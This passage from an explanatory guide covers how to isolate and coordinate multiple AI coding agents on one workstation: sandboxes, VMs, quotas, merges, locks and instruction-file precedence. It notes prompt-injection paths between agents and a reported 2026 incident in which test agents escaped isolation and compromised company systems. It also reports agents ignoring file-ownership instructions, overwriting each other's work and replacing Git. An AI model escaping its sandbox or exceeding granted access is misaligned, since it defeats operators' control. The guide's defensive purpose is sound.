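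Dana can also make the shared resource one-way. If Agent C can add bug reports to a folder but can't read the repository, customer data can't reach the internet through the repository, but a stranger's instructions can still pass from Agent C to Agent A. If Agent C can only read what Agent A writes, strangers' text can't reach Agent A, but customer data can get out. Dana has to choose whether to protect Agent A or the customer data, or else read everything that passes between the agents.

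A one-way folder can still leak a little information from the reader back to the writer if the writer can detect when the files are in use. Lampson's remedy for a similar case was to give the reader a copy, so the writer can't tell whether anyone is reading. Copying a finished report from one agent's folder to another's is therefore safer than letting both agents open the same folder.

The remaining choice is to put the agents on separate physical or virtual machines. This removes accidental channels such as temporary folders and open local connections, and it contains more of the damage if an agent takes control of its machine. It doesn't remove arrows that pass through a remote service. If Agent A uploads its work to the company's code host and Agent C downloads it on another machine, customer data can still reach the internet.

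### How far apart to put them

Stronger separation means the agents share less software. The table gives typical start-up times, which vary with the computer and what has to load.

| Separation | What the agents still share | Typical start-up | Known kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes under separate accounts | Kernel, disk, background services | Milliseconds | Kernel flaws, overlooked folders, services that act for any account |
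| Containers | Kernel, container-management software | Under a second once installed | Kernel flaws, shared folders, access to the management software |
| Small virtual machines | Hypervisor, processor and memory hardware | A fraction of a second to a few seconds | Hypervisor flaws, shared folders, leaks through hardware |
| Separate cloud machines | The provider's management services, often its hardware | Tens of seconds to minutes | Management faults, stolen credentials, leaks through hardware |

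Process sandboxes and containers fail if an agent exploits a flaw in the kernel they share with the rest of the computer. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that takes over that kernel still has to get through the hypervisor.

Microsoft recommends process isolation for coding agents because developers need quick responses. For agents that handle sensitive data or run untrusted code, it recommends small virtual machines. Its cloud option runs the agent on a disposable machine separate from the user's computer.

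CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes the security company's stricter arrangement for testing agents built to attack computers. Each harness runs in its own virtual machine, never on an employee's workstation, and the company can restore the virtual machine to an earlier state. The virtual machine holds containers and a process sandbox. The sandbox wouldn't stop a kernel exploit, so CrowdStrike never uses it alone.

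CrowdStrike reports that none of its attacking agents has escaped, but it doesn't say how many trials it ran, and it sells security products. Its reasons for using several layers are still sound. The arrangement suits agents that can work alone better than it suits Dana's coding agents, which have to change the same code.

### Lessons from shared clouds

Cloud companies have long run programs for customers who don't trust one another and may not know who else is on the same computer. In 2009, Thomas Ristenpart and colleagues tested how well Amazon's cloud kept customers apart. They had about a 40% chance of getting a virtual machine onto the same physical computer as a chosen target for a few dollars. They could then estimate the target's activity from its effect on the shared processor cache, a small, fast memory. The researchers recommended letting customers pay for a computer of their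 own.

This is Lampson's covert channel on a commercial service, and cloud providers have had to deal with others since. Dana can mostly ignore it while her agents share folders, because an agent can leak a whole file at once through a shared folder. It would matter more if she kept very valuable secrets on the same computer as an agent she had strong reason to distrust.

Amazon's Lambda service, which runs short programs on request, first used containers to separate one customer's programs from each other and virtual machines to separate customers. Amazon then built Firecracker, a small program that runs virtual machines and supports only the few virtual devices Lambda's programs need. In 2020, its engineers reported that a Firecracker machine could start running an application in about an eighth of a second and needed less than 5 megabytes of extra memory, which made it practical to give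 each program its own virtual machine.

Dana could separate the agents in a similar way. Agents A and B work on the same code for the same person, so separate accounts and sandboxes may be enough to isolate them from each other. Agent C reads text from strangers, so it should have its own virtual machine. A full desktop system would need far more memory and take far longer to start than Firecracker's figures suggest, but startup time matters less for an always-on assistant because it seldom restarts.

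Isolation between tenants also depends on the services that create and manage their machines. In 2021, researchers at Palo Alto Networks showed that a customer of Microsoft's Azure Container Instances could break out of a container, take over the software managing the whole group of computers, and gain control of other customers' containers. Microsoft fixed the flaws.

Agents have already found this kind of weakness. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, in internal tests with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gregory and colleagues add that the agents communicated through shared channels. On Dana's workstation, the equivalents of this shared infrastructure are her credential broker, her backup program and any service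 that starts containers. Each belongs in the graph, with arrows to and from every agent that can use it.

### Quotas

An agent can harm its neighbors without reading or changing any of their files. If Agent A starts a build that fills the memory, the operating system may shut down Agent B in the middle of an edit. Dana can limit what each agent uses, as cloud companies do with their tenants. On Linux, control groups apply a limit to an agent and every process it starts.

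Processor time and memory need different kinds of limits. The operating system can take a processor away from a busy program almost immediately, so Dana can give each agent a share that applies only when others are waiting, which lets Agent A use the whole processor at night. Memory is harder to take back, so each agent needs a fixed maximum. On a workstation with 32 gigabytes, she might allow 12 for Agent A, 8 for Agent B and 4 for Agent C. Even if all three reach their limits, 8 gigabytes remain for Dana and the operating system.

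Remote services have limits too, and separate machines don't help if the agents use the same account. Suppose the mail service accepts 5,000 requests an hour for Dana's account, and Agent C checks for new mail every second. Agent C then uses 3,600 requests an hour, which leaves 1,400 for Dana's own mail program and everything else. The service probably won't divide the allowance among these programs, so a proxy or broker on her side has to limit Agent C's requests.

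CrowdStrike also limits the length of each run, the number of tasks an agent does in parallel, and its spending. When an agent reaches a limit, the system refuses the action, and only a person can raise the limit. An agent that repeatedly reaches a limit is reviewed. Because these limits only restrict how much an agent does, they can't distinguish a large legitimate job from a harmful one. They also do little to prevent leaks, because a file with thousands of customer records may be smaller than one photograph. Agents that start one another need a budget for the whole chain in addition to their individual limits.

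### Why Dana can't copy the cloud

Cloud tenants seldom need one another's data, so a provider can block nearly every path for data between two tenants without inconveniencing either. Tenants that do want to exchange something can set up a specific connection for it.

Dana's coding agents are useful because they work on the same files. If she put A and B on separate machines with no shared repository, she would have to carry every change between them herself. Connecting the machines through the code host would restore much of the path between the agents that she had removed. The cloud's methods can close the channels she doesn't want, such as shared memory and temporary folders, but she still has to decide which of the useful ones to keep.

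Whether agents may share a host depends on what each one reads and where it can send data. Agents A and B may share one under her usual permission table, although both download packages from the internet and could encounter injected text there. The risk changes when either one gets the customer records. Agent C needs to be kept separate from both, but that won't stop it from reading private mail and contacting any website on its own.

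| Agents and permissions | What the calculation finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, usual permissions | Code can reach their vendors, the code host and package sites; customer data has no path out | Share the host, with separate accounts, sandboxes and quotas |
| A with the customer data file, alongside B | Customer data can pass through the repository to B's vendor | Don't share; run A in a disposable virtual machine with a local model, no network and its own copy of the code, and review its changes before they leave |
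| C alongside A and B, usual permissions | No path through a listed resource, but a forgotten folder or kernel flaw could create one | Use the same computer, with C in its own virtual machine and no shared folders |
| C with access to the repository | Strangers' text can reach A and B, and code can reach any website | Refuse; let C add reports to a one-way folder that Dana reads first |
| C alone | Mail can reach any website through C | Give mail and browsing separate accounts with no shared files |

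## Handling files that several agents edit at once

File permissions let Agents A and B both change the repository, but can't ensure that each save starts from the latest version.

### Lost updates and broken combinations

In Dana's repository, a file called `pricing.py` adds up an order:

```
SHIPPING = 5

def total(items):
    subtotal = sum(items)
    return subtotal + SHIPPING
```

Dana asks Agent A to raise the shipping charge to 7 and Agent B to round totals to two decimal places.

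| Time | What happens | Shipping charge in the file | Rounding in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Agent A reads version 1 | 5 | No |
| 10:01 | Agent B reads version 1 | 5 | No |
| 10:04 | Agent A saves its edit | 7 | No |
| 10:06 | Agent B saves its edited copy of version 1 | 5 | Yes |

Agent A's change is gone. Both agents had permission for every step, and neither received an error. Engineers call this a lost update. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) defines the underlying pattern by the order of events:

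B reads < A saves < B saves

The definition also covers a save to a different file if B based it on text that A has since changed. This can happen with any programs that share files, but agents leave more time for it because a model may spend minutes composing an edit after it reads a file.

Edits to different files can clash too. Suppose Agent A changes `total(items)` to `total(items, country)` to add tax, and updates every existing call. Meanwhile, Agent B creates a receipt page in another file and has it call `total(items)`. The program works in each agent's version. The edits merge without a conflict because the agents changed different lines, but the receipt page fails because it doesn't supply a country.

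*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) distinguishes textual conflicts, which a merging tool can detect from the text alone, from build conflicts, in which the merged program fails to build. In a semantic conflict, the merged program builds and runs but does the wrong thing. For example, if Agent A switched all prices from euros to cents while Agent B added a discount of 5, meaning euros, customers would get only 5 cents off.

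### Turns, ownership and locks

Most remedies for these problems are older than AI agents. They differ in which problems they catch and in how much they depend on every agent cooperating.

| Remedy | What it prevents or detects | What it misses | If one vendor's agent ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One writer at a time | Simultaneous edits | Plans based on text the agent read before its turn | File permissions can block its saves |
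| Ownership of paths | Two agents saving the same file | Changes to files that the other agent only reads | File permissions can block its saves |
| Lock on a file | Two agents editing the same file | Clashes between files | Its save can overwrite the lock holder's work |
| Version check on saving | Saves based on an old version | Incompatible edits based on current text | Its save can overwrite newer work |
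| Separate copies and a merge | Edits to the same lines | Clean merges that break the program | Its edits stay in its own copy, if its account can't write elsewhere |
| Claims before writing | Overlap between planned edits | Work that nobody declared | Its direct saves bypass the claims, unless only the claim service can write |

The most cautious arrangement is to have agents take turns. Dana can enforce this by giving only one agent's account write access to the repository at a time. Each agent then has to reread the files when its turn starts, because it may still be working from old text. *CoAgent* (2026) notes that systems that run agents in sequence either pass on the updated context or clear the old context to force a fresh reading.

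Under path ownership, each agent edits only its own files, so Agent A might own the server code and Agent B the website. *CoAgent* reports that Claude Code's agent teams divide files this way through a prompt. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) found that agents often broke such instructions and silently overwrote one another's work. File permissions would prevent these overwrites for any vendor's agent, but they wouldn't stop Agent B from building on a function that Agent A is about to change. When a manager agent split programming work among up to four others, 91.4% of the tasks covered a single file, yet half showed signs of depending on another task.

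A lock reserves a file for one agent until that agent has finished with it. The agent has to hold the lock from the time it reads the file until it saves it. If Agent B had held a lock only while saving, the shipping change would still have been lost. Ordinary file locks on Linux are advisory, so they stop only programs that check for them.

*AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) gives agents a shared tool for claiming files. The tool refuses a claim on a file that another agent holds. The prompt tells agents to claim a file before writing to it, but nothing enforces this, so an agent that skips the claim can still save its changes. Cho and Lee prefer this to strict locking because an agent sometimes fixes a bug in another agent's file.

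On a demanding programming task, two Claude agents using AgentRoom averaged 0.669 out of 1, compared with 0.544 for one agent. An AI model assigned the scores. Two agents in separate folders scored only 0.456, because one agent's main file replaced the other's when the researchers combined their work. The researchers kept the later version of each file, which is cruder than a proper merge. Three and four agents did worse than two.

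AgentRoom also shows that agents from different vendors can use one lock service. However, Gemini CLI crashed until the researchers changed how the service formatted its messages, and Codex CLI kept crashing with one of OpenAI's smaller models. Claude paired with Codex scored 0.721 and Claude paired with Gemini scored 0.542, but with three runs each, these figures are weak evidence about the effect of mixing vendors.

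A version check lets agents edit files without reserving them first. Each file has a version number that rises with every save, and an agent must state which version it read when it saves. If an agent tries to save changes based on version 1 when the file is already at version 2, the check rejects the save and returns the new text. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) points out that databases and websites have long used checks like this.

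STORM, Liu and colleagues' system, checks every file the agent has read, not just the one it is saving. It would catch Agent B's outdated call to `total` if Agent B had read `pricing.py` before Agent A changed it. But if Agent B saved the receipt page first, Agent A could then change `total` without having read that page, and STORM would not detect the problem.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, teams using STORM passed 82.5% of the tests in the average repository, compared with 63.8% for teams using separate copies and 66.4% for a single agent. STORM also beat separate copies with the two other models tested, but with those models a single agent did better than either kind of team. STORM's agents could edit files only through its own tool, whereas Dana's harnesses have their own tools and shells. The kernel handles every read and save on her machine, but it can't determine which read an edit is based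 on. If Agent B searched the folder at 10:05, Agent B would appear up to date even though its model was still working from version 1.

### Separate copies and a three-way merge

Dana can avoid lost updates by giving each agent its own copy of the repository and combining the results later. A three-way merge compares both copies with their common ancestor, the last version they shared. Here is the merge for the edits to `pricing.py`:

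| Common ancestor | Agent A's copy | Agent B's copy | Merged file |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SHIPPING = 5` | `SHIPPING = 7` | `SHIPPING = 5` | `SHIPPING = 7` |
| `def total(items):` | Same | Same | Same |
| `subtotal = sum(items)` | Same | Same | Same |
| `return subtotal + SHIPPING` | Same | `return round(subtotal + SHIPPING, 2)` | `return round(subtotal + SHIPPING, 2)` |

Without the ancestor, the tool would find a 7 in one copy and a 5 in the other and couldn't tell which was the edit. When the tool has the ancestor and only one agent changed a passage, it takes that agent's version. If both agents made the same change, it takes that change. If they made different changes, it reports a conflict. For example, if Agent B had set the shipping charge to 6, somebody would have to choose between 6 and 7.

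Git, the program that most projects use to keep their history, can create extra working copies called worktrees. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) recommends them as the safest default for concurrent changes, but describes gaps in how Claude Code enforces them. While a session is in a worktree, Claude Code blocks its editing tools from changing the main copy, but it doesn't track what shell commands write. Agent teams don't get separate worktrees. Worktrees also share the folder that holds the repository's history.

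Giving each agent a full copy of the repository under a separate account is a stronger arrangement, and it doesn't require any vendor's agreement. Dana can change her permission table so that Agents A and B can read the shared repository but write only to their own copies. A third account, which runs no agent, merges their work. Agent A can also upload to the company's code host, so Dana should protect the main version there as well.

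Some resources are impractical to copy. *CoAgent* gives production databases and running server clusters as examples. If two agents change a live server's settings, Dana can't merge the results afterward.

### Conflicts between agents' pull requests

A pull request is a set of changes that its author asks a project to merge. Xu and colleagues examined 33,596 agent pull requests in 2,807 GitHub repositories, dated from December 2024 to July 2025, and found that 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's. Only 0.5% of the overlapping pairs came from different vendors' agents. That share may well be higher now, since the data come from an early period and the dataset's creators collected each agent's work separately.

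The researchers then replayed the merge for a sample of pairs, with at most one same-vendor pair and one cross-vendor pair from each repository. They could test 716 pairs and found textual conflicts in 41.7% of the cross-vendor pairs and 19.8% of the same-vendor pairs.

In October 2026, the same three researchers found a smaller gap between mixed-vendor and same-vendor pairs than in their earlier results, which could suggest that mixing vendors doubles the risk. In *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) compared both kinds of pair within the same 60 repositories. The risk was 43.3% for mixed-vendor pairs and 28.3% for same-vendor pairs (p = 0.078). If vendors made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time, so the researchers don't claim a vendor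 effect.

Some products also conflict more than others whatever they are paired with. *AgenticFlict* (2026) found this difference too. Subramanian and colleagues used each product's conflict rate with itself to estimate that 37.4% of the cross-vendor pairs would conflict, close to the 41.7% they observed. I wouldn't treat this as proof that mixing vendors is harmless, because only 21 of the 60 repositories had a conflict in one kind of pair but not the other.

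The other finding is more useful to Dana. Of the 167 conflicts, 79 (47.3%) involved pull requests that had edited no file in common. Such conflicts can arise when pull requests start from different versions of the repository. Suppose Agent A copies the repository on Monday and edits `pricing.py`. On Wednesday a colleague changes the same lines of `pricing.py` in the shared version. On Thursday Agent B makes a fresh copy and edits only the receipt page.

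The agents edited different files. But the common ancestor of their copies is Monday's version, and Agent B's copy has since gained the colleague's change to `pricing.py`. Merging the copies therefore produces a conflict in a file that Agent B never edited. To check this explanation, Subramanian and colleagues tried to replay each pair's own edits from a common starting point. They managed it for 48 of the 79 pairs, and all 48 merged cleanly. The data can't show whether any of these pull requests would have conflicted with the project's main version anyway.

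A tool that compares lists of edited files would miss nearly half of such conflicts. The real merge check took a median of 0.02 seconds, and 95% of checks finished within half a second. The paper recommends verifying everything when exact replay takes little time.

Scheduling work to avoid overlap adds far more time. In a simulation based on 19,397 pull requests from 97 repositories, handling them one at a time added a median of 167.3% to the total time. A scheduler given the exact list of files each pull request would edit added 33.4%. One that used only information available at the start to predict overlaps added 65.0% and removed a median of 91.7% of the overlaps. The simulation assumed that agents wouldn't change their behavior while waiting, and it counted shared files, not actual conflicts.

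### Messages and claims before writing

Agents could try to prevent conflicts by telling each other their plans. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 652 tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each task gives two agents different but compatible features to add to the same code, usually by changing overlapping or related parts. The agents work in separate containers and can message each other at any time. The benchmark then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

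Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent doing both jobs. Messages between the agents reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly improve success. In one case, the agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use. Among 50 failures the researchers reviewed by hand, the most common cause was that an agent ignored what its partner had told it (42%), followed by an agent not doing what it had promised (32%).

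On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The models tested are now well out of date, and newer ones may coordinate better. But agents can still avoid editing the same lines without agreeing on a design, and Dana's agents don't exchange messages at all.

A claim is firmer than a message because software can act on it. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) requires each agent to claim the files or parts of files it will change and to state which version it starts from. A program that contains no AI model compares the claims and lets compatible work proceed in parallel. If two claims clash, it makes the agents take turns or plan again. Each new writer gets a higher number, and the system refuses requests with a lower one, so an agent that stalls and resumes an hour later can't overwrite its successor's work.

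All this depends on agents saving files through Claim Plane. Nikolaev acknowledges that the guarantee weakens if a harness can write to files directly, though the system can detect a change it didn't make and refuse to continue. *ATM* (Huang, 2026) describes a similar design in which agents propose changes and a neutral program applies them. On Dana's workstation, that program could run under the only account with write access to the shared files. An uncooperative agent might then have its own work rejected, but it couldn't damage anyone else's.

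Nikolaev's larger *Claim Plane* study (2026) tested claims on 30 pairs of CooperBench features, half of which were labeled as conflicting in the benchmark. Each pair ran three times under each of four arrangements, for 360 runs. Under fixed claims, an agent reserved everything it might change. Under adjustable claims, it reserved only what it was sure to change and, when needed, could add other parts it had listed.

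| Arrangement | Both features worked | Changes combined successfully | Runs in which agents took turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents at once | 23.3% | 65.6% | 0% |
| Fixed claims | 50.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Adjustable claims | 22.2% | 46.7% | 40.0% |
| Always taking turns | 50.0% | 95.6% | 100% |

Fixed claims doubled the success rate, but mostly by making the agents take turns. That success rate was no higher than when one agent ran after the other, and the estimated time per run was slightly longer, at 188 seconds against 181. Running both agents at once took an estimated 134 seconds.

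Adjustable claims failed for a different reason. The system stopped 46 of the 90 runs because an agent tried to edit something it hadn't declared. In 45 of those, the agent had declared the right file but the wrong part of it. Agents often discover what they need to change only after they start, so a claim system needs to let them amend their claims safely.

Having agents take turns helped only where their work overlapped. On the conflicting pairs, success rose from 6.7% when both agents worked at once to 60.0% when they took turns. On the other pairs, it was 40.0% either way. The 30 pairs came from only seven underlying tasks, and the same model did all the coding, so the exact figures may not carry over to other projects.

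### Parallel helpers from one vendor

Coordination is difficult even when one vendor controls every agent. Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code can each start sub-agents, helpers that work in parallel under a main agent. In October 2026, *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues) tested all three products on 354 programming tasks, with and without sub-agents, for a total of 2,124 runs.

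Sub-agents helped most on the longest tasks. On LoopsBench, a benchmark of sustained development work, they raised Claude Code's success rate from 7.1% to 21.4% and Codex's from 21.4% to 25.0%, while Kimi Code's stayed at 25.0%. LoopsBench has only 28 tasks, so Claude Code's improvement amounts to four more successes. On 100 short bug-fixing tasks, Claude Code's success rate fell from 83% to 59% and Kimi Code's from 77% to 59%, while Codex's didn't change. Overall, the products used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) with sub-agents and took longer on average.

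The researchers read all 1,062 runs with the feature on and identified 804 coordination failures. Problems with shared files and merging made up 33.2% of them, and simultaneous writes alone made up 26.5%. In one run, a Codex sub-agent replaced a program file that the main agent had already written and built. In another, two Claude Code sub-agents each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder, so one continued with the other's test data. A sub-agent also replaced the computer's copy of Git.

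The separate accounts already keep Dana's agents from replacing Git, but she should also give each agent its own temporary folder. Neither measure protects a vendor's sub-agents from each other, since they normally run under the same account.

### Choosing a check

Dana should run a merge check on every pair of finished changes, since each check takes a fraction of a second. She can also run it on unfinished copies to find a conflict before the agents build much on it. A clean merge is enough for text that no program depends on, such as meeting notes, though someone should still read the result if its accuracy matters.

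If either change affects code, settings or the packages a program uses, she should build the merged version and run the tests on it before accepting it. Testing each copy separately isn't enough, because the receipt page and the new `total` function both worked until someone combined them. The tests should run in a sandbox with no credentials, because they run code that agents wrote. They catch only the errors they check for, so the mistake with euros and cents would get through unless a test checked the amount of a discounted order.

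Dana should make the agents take turns when they need to change the same function or an interface between their parts, when the tests cover too little to be trusted, or when they share a resource that has only one copy, such as a live database. Agent A would finish the new `total` function, Dana would merge and test it, and Agent B would start the receipt page from the merged code. The delay is worth accepting for those tasks, but not for the whole repository. Taking turns won't help if the agents have opposing instructions, because each would undo the other's work on its turn.

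## Settling conflicting instructions

Agent A has instructions to indent the code in Dana's repository by two spaces, and Agent B has instructions to indent it by four. Each time one agent edits a file, it reverses the other's indentation. Both agents have permission to edit and start from the latest version, so version checks and merges don't detect the conflict.

### Three kinds of conflict

A permission can conflict with a prohibition. Suppose Dana's settings let Agent A run any Git command, but the company forbids agents to push to the main branch on the code host. Software can settle whether Agent A may push there, because the answer is either yes or no and someone can decide in advance which rule takes priority.

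Two instructions can be impossible to follow together, as in the indentation example. Blocking one agent would end the conflict but wouldn't determine which indentation style the project should use.

Two agents can also reasonably read the same vague instruction differently. Dana writes "keep the packages up to date" in the project's notes. Agent A installs the newest version of every package. Agent B takes the instruction to mean security fixes only, so it moves a package back to an older version. Ranking the sources of instructions wouldn't help, since both agents are following the same sentence. Dana has to say what she meant, for example that agents should install security fixes and ask before any larger upgrade.

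The conflicts over indentation and packages would look much the same in the repository's history, because both would show two agents undoing each other's work. Dana has to find out what each agent read before she can choose a remedy.

### Who may give instructions

| Source | Example on Dana's workstation | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Law and the company | Customer records must stay inside the company | Limits that nobody at the workstation can relax |
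| The host's owner | Agent C runs in its own virtual machine | Access to the machine, within the company's limits |
| The user | "Prepare version 214" | The task, within the limits above |
| A vendor's built-in rules | The agent refuses to write malicious software | What that vendor's agent is willing to do |
| Project instruction files | "Run the tests before saving to the history" | How to work in that project |
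| Text met during work | "Forward this to all your contacts", in a stranger's mail | Nothing |

Dana has two of these roles. The company owns the workstation but lets her administer it, so she sets its limits as administrator and gives the agents tasks as a user.

The vendors' rules are hard to rank because Dana can't change them and may not be able to read them. Anthropic, for example, doesn't publish Claude Code's system prompt, the text the harness gives the model before the user's request. A vendor can make its agent refuse a task that everyone else permits, but can't give the agent access that the host denies.

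Project instruction files should rank near the bottom because anyone who can change the repository can usually change them. If one comes with code Dana has just downloaded, it should get no more trust than a message from a stranger until she has read it.

### How coding agents load instruction files

Harnesses differ in which files they read. The table shows which files each one reads by default from a project's main folder when the agent starts there.

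| Files present | Claude Code reads | Codex reads | Copilot CLI reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| `AGENTS.md` | `AGENTS.md` | `AGENTS.md` | `AGENTS.md` |
| `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md` | `CLAUDE.md` | `AGENTS.md` | Both |
| `AGENTS.md` and `AGENTS.override.md` | `AGENTS.md` | `AGENTS.override.md` | `AGENTS.md` |
| `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.local.md` | `CLAUDE.local.md` | `AGENTS.md` | `AGENTS.md` |

These differences could explain the indentation. If Agent A loads files as Claude Code does and Agent B as Codex does, Agent A could find two spaces in `CLAUDE.md` while Agent B finds four in `AGENTS.md`. The last row covers `CLAUDE.local.md`, which holds one person's private notes on a project. Soldani warns that adding this file silently stops Claude Code from reading the shared `AGENTS.md`. If Dana added one, Dana's agent would follow different rules from a colleague's copy of the same product.

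Agents can also differ in how they handle instruction files with the same name in different folders. According to the AGENTS.md website, the file closest to the one being edited takes precedence. But according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex only collects files from the project's main folder down to the folder where it started. If Dana starts Codex in the main folder, it won't automatically load `website/AGENTS.md` when it edits a page in `website/`. Claude Code can load that file when it opens something in the folder.

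The harnesses differ in how they handle contradictions in the loaded text. Codex puts the nearest file last and treats it as overriding the earlier ones. Claude Code also puts the nearest file last, but Anthropic says that the files don't override one another and that the model may choose between contradictory instructions "arbitrarily". GitHub defines no general order for Copilot CLI's files and advises users to avoid conflicts.

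Vendors also disagree about whether a company's instructions should outrank a person's. GitHub says Copilot generally gives priority to personal instructions, then the repository's, then the organization's. Cursor puts team rules first, then the project's, then the user's. If the company wants comments in English and Dana prefers Danish, Copilot should write them in Danish and Cursor in English.

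The company's instructions may not reach the workstation. GitHub's *Copilot organization custom instructions are generally available* (2026) lists where they apply, which includes chat on GitHub's website, code review and the cloud agent. The list omits Copilot CLI, which runs on the user's computer. According to GitHub's table of supported files, the cloud agent reads `AGENTS.md`, but the website's chat doesn't.

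No published study seems to measure how often a project's instruction files contradict each other, or which instruction agents follow when they do. Zarzycki's census found that when a project has both `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`, one usually points to the other, which should prevent many contradictions. Anthropic has added a command that checks for contradictions, so they are presumably common enough to cause trouble. By default, the command checks both of those files but not the instruction files that only Copilot or Cursor reads.

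Dana can check which instruction files each agent loaded for her project in a few minutes. Claude Code and Copilot CLI have commands that list them, and Codex's logs can show them too. If the lists differ, she should compare the files before deciding that either model is at fault.

### How they rank settings

Settings follow a firmer order. When two files set the same option, Claude Code uses the company's managed settings first, then options given at startup, then the user's private settings for the project, then the project's shared settings, and finally the user's general settings. But it merges the permission lists from all of these. So if Dana's general settings prohibit a command, the prohibition still applies even when the project's settings, which normally take precedence over hers, permit it.

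For commands that run outside its sandbox, Codex applies the strictest matching rule, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. But if a user belongs to several groups with their own company policies, OpenAI's *Managed configuration* explains that Codex applies only the first matching policy and doesn't fill its gaps from the others. Suppose Dana is in the developers' group, whose policy limits the sandbox, and the contractors' group, whose policy requires approvals. If the developers' policy comes first, the contractors' approval requirement doesn't apply to her.

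Company settings can also fail to load. Codex can download its restrictions from OpenAI's service, but if the download fails and it has no valid saved copy, it continues without them. A restrictions file in a system folder on the workstation doesn't depend on the download.

Soldani describes an exception in Claude Code too. On an individual account with no managed settings, an installed "mod", an add-on that runs inside the harness, can approve a call that a prohibition would otherwise block. With managed settings in place, the prohibition holds. An organization can also make Claude Code ignore permission rules in user and project files. Dana should therefore put her most important rules in the managed settings file, owned by the administrator account, even though she is the only user.

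### One request, two answers

Suppose the folder with the customer data file also contains `format.txt`, which lists the column names but no records. Two rules cover it:

Rule 1: no agent may read anything in the customer folder

Rule 2: Agent A may read `format.txt` in the customer folder

Agent A asks to read `format.txt`, and both rules match the request. If prohibitions always take precedence, Rule 1 applies and the request is denied. If the most specific rule takes precedence, Rule 2 applies because it names a single file, and the request is allowed.

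| Method | Answer to Agent A | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deny overrides: any matching prohibition wins | No | A separate permission can't make an exception |
| Most specific rule wins | Yes | Anyone who can add a narrow permission can get around a broad prohibition |
| First match: the earliest matching rule wins | No if Rule 1 comes first, yes if Rule 2 does | Reordering the list changes the policy |
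| Default deny: refuse if no rule matches | None, since both rules match | It needs another method for conflicts |

"Most specific" can also be ambiguous. If one rule applies to Agent A and a whole folder, and another applies to every agent and a single file, it isn't obvious which is more specific.

XACML, an access-control language from the standards body OASIS, requires the author of a policy to name the method for combining its rules. The standard methods include deny-overrides, permit-overrides and first-applicable, but none that prefers the most specific rule. Another method combines whole policies and reports an error if more than one applies, which can be useful if the policies were never supposed to overlap.

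Cedar, a policy language developed at Amazon, offers no such choice. Its rule combines default deny with deny-overrides:

allow if at least one permission matches and no prohibition matches

The order of the rules makes no difference. To let Agent A read `format.txt`, the author has to write the exception into the prohibition itself, using the word "unless". Tigera's *Multi-Layer Policy for Securing AI Agents* gives an example that forbids an agent from making network connections unless the destination is on an approved list. I think this is the right choice for Dana's prohibitions, because whoever controls the prohibition also controls its exceptions.

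Harnesses don't use one method consistently. Anthropic specifies that in Claude Code's permission rules, prohibitions take precedence over other rules, however specific those are. But Soldani notes that in the sandbox's read rules, the rule with the more specific path takes precedence. Dana's two rules could therefore have different results depending on which part of the same product she writes them for.

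Agent programs also differ in how they handle rules that ask for approval. Dana might allow all Git commands but want a prompt before any upload. Claude Code checks "ask" rules before "allow" rules, so it would prompt her. Docker's agent software checks "allow" rules first, so it would upload without prompting her. She would have to narrow the "allow" rule to get a prompt there.

If Dana copies her rules into three harnesses, she may get three policies. Host-level rules avoid this because one program combines them for every agent. Tigera proposes writing rules once in Cedar and enforcing them both at a relay for the agents' calls and in the kernel, though only some rules can be translated for the kernel. Tigera sells such products, but Dana could apply the same principle with simpler tools.

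### Why a prohibition can't choose between two duties

Deny-overrides works because an agent can obey any number of prohibitions at once by doing nothing. Duties are different, because an agent that does nothing fails to carry out any of them. The two indentation orders require:

Agent A's order: indentation = 2

Agent B's order: indentation = 4

No version of the file satisfies both orders. If Dana stops both agents from editing it, the file keeps whichever style was saved last, so one order prevails by accident. Limiting how often the agents can trigger each other would have the same result.

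XACML has a limited form of duty called an obligation, an action that must accompany a decision, such as recording that someone opened a file. If the program enforcing the policy can't carry out every obligation attached to a permission, it must refuse access. This rule is sensible for protecting a file, but it doesn't ensure that an agent completes a required task such as formatting code.

Dana could assign formatting to Agent A and tell Agent B to leave it alone. This is simple, but the host can't enforce it through file permissions, because a save that changes indentation looks to the host like any other save. Assigning each job to one agent works better when Dana can separate the jobs by folder or account than when a job touches every file.

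She could also set a priority, such as the project's style over any personal preference. That works if the orders come from sources of different rank and the agent has read both. Here each agent has read only its own file, so neither can detect the conflict. A priority also can't help if both orders come from Dana.

For formatting, locking the decision is better. Dana chooses four spaces in the settings of a formatter, a program that lays out code by fixed rules, and makes those settings read-only for the agents. The account that merges their work runs the formatter on every change before accepting it. Agent A may still write two spaces in its own copy, but the merged file will have four. No vendor has to cooperate, because the formatter enforces Dana's choice without using an AI model.

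A program can't settle every conflict between instructions. If Agent A has instructions to make the receipt page faster and Agent B has instructions to make it more detailed, a person has to decide how much delay is acceptable. The merging account can hold both changes and show Dana the two versions, along with the instructions that led to each. She should write her answer into the project's instructions, or the same question may come up in the next session.

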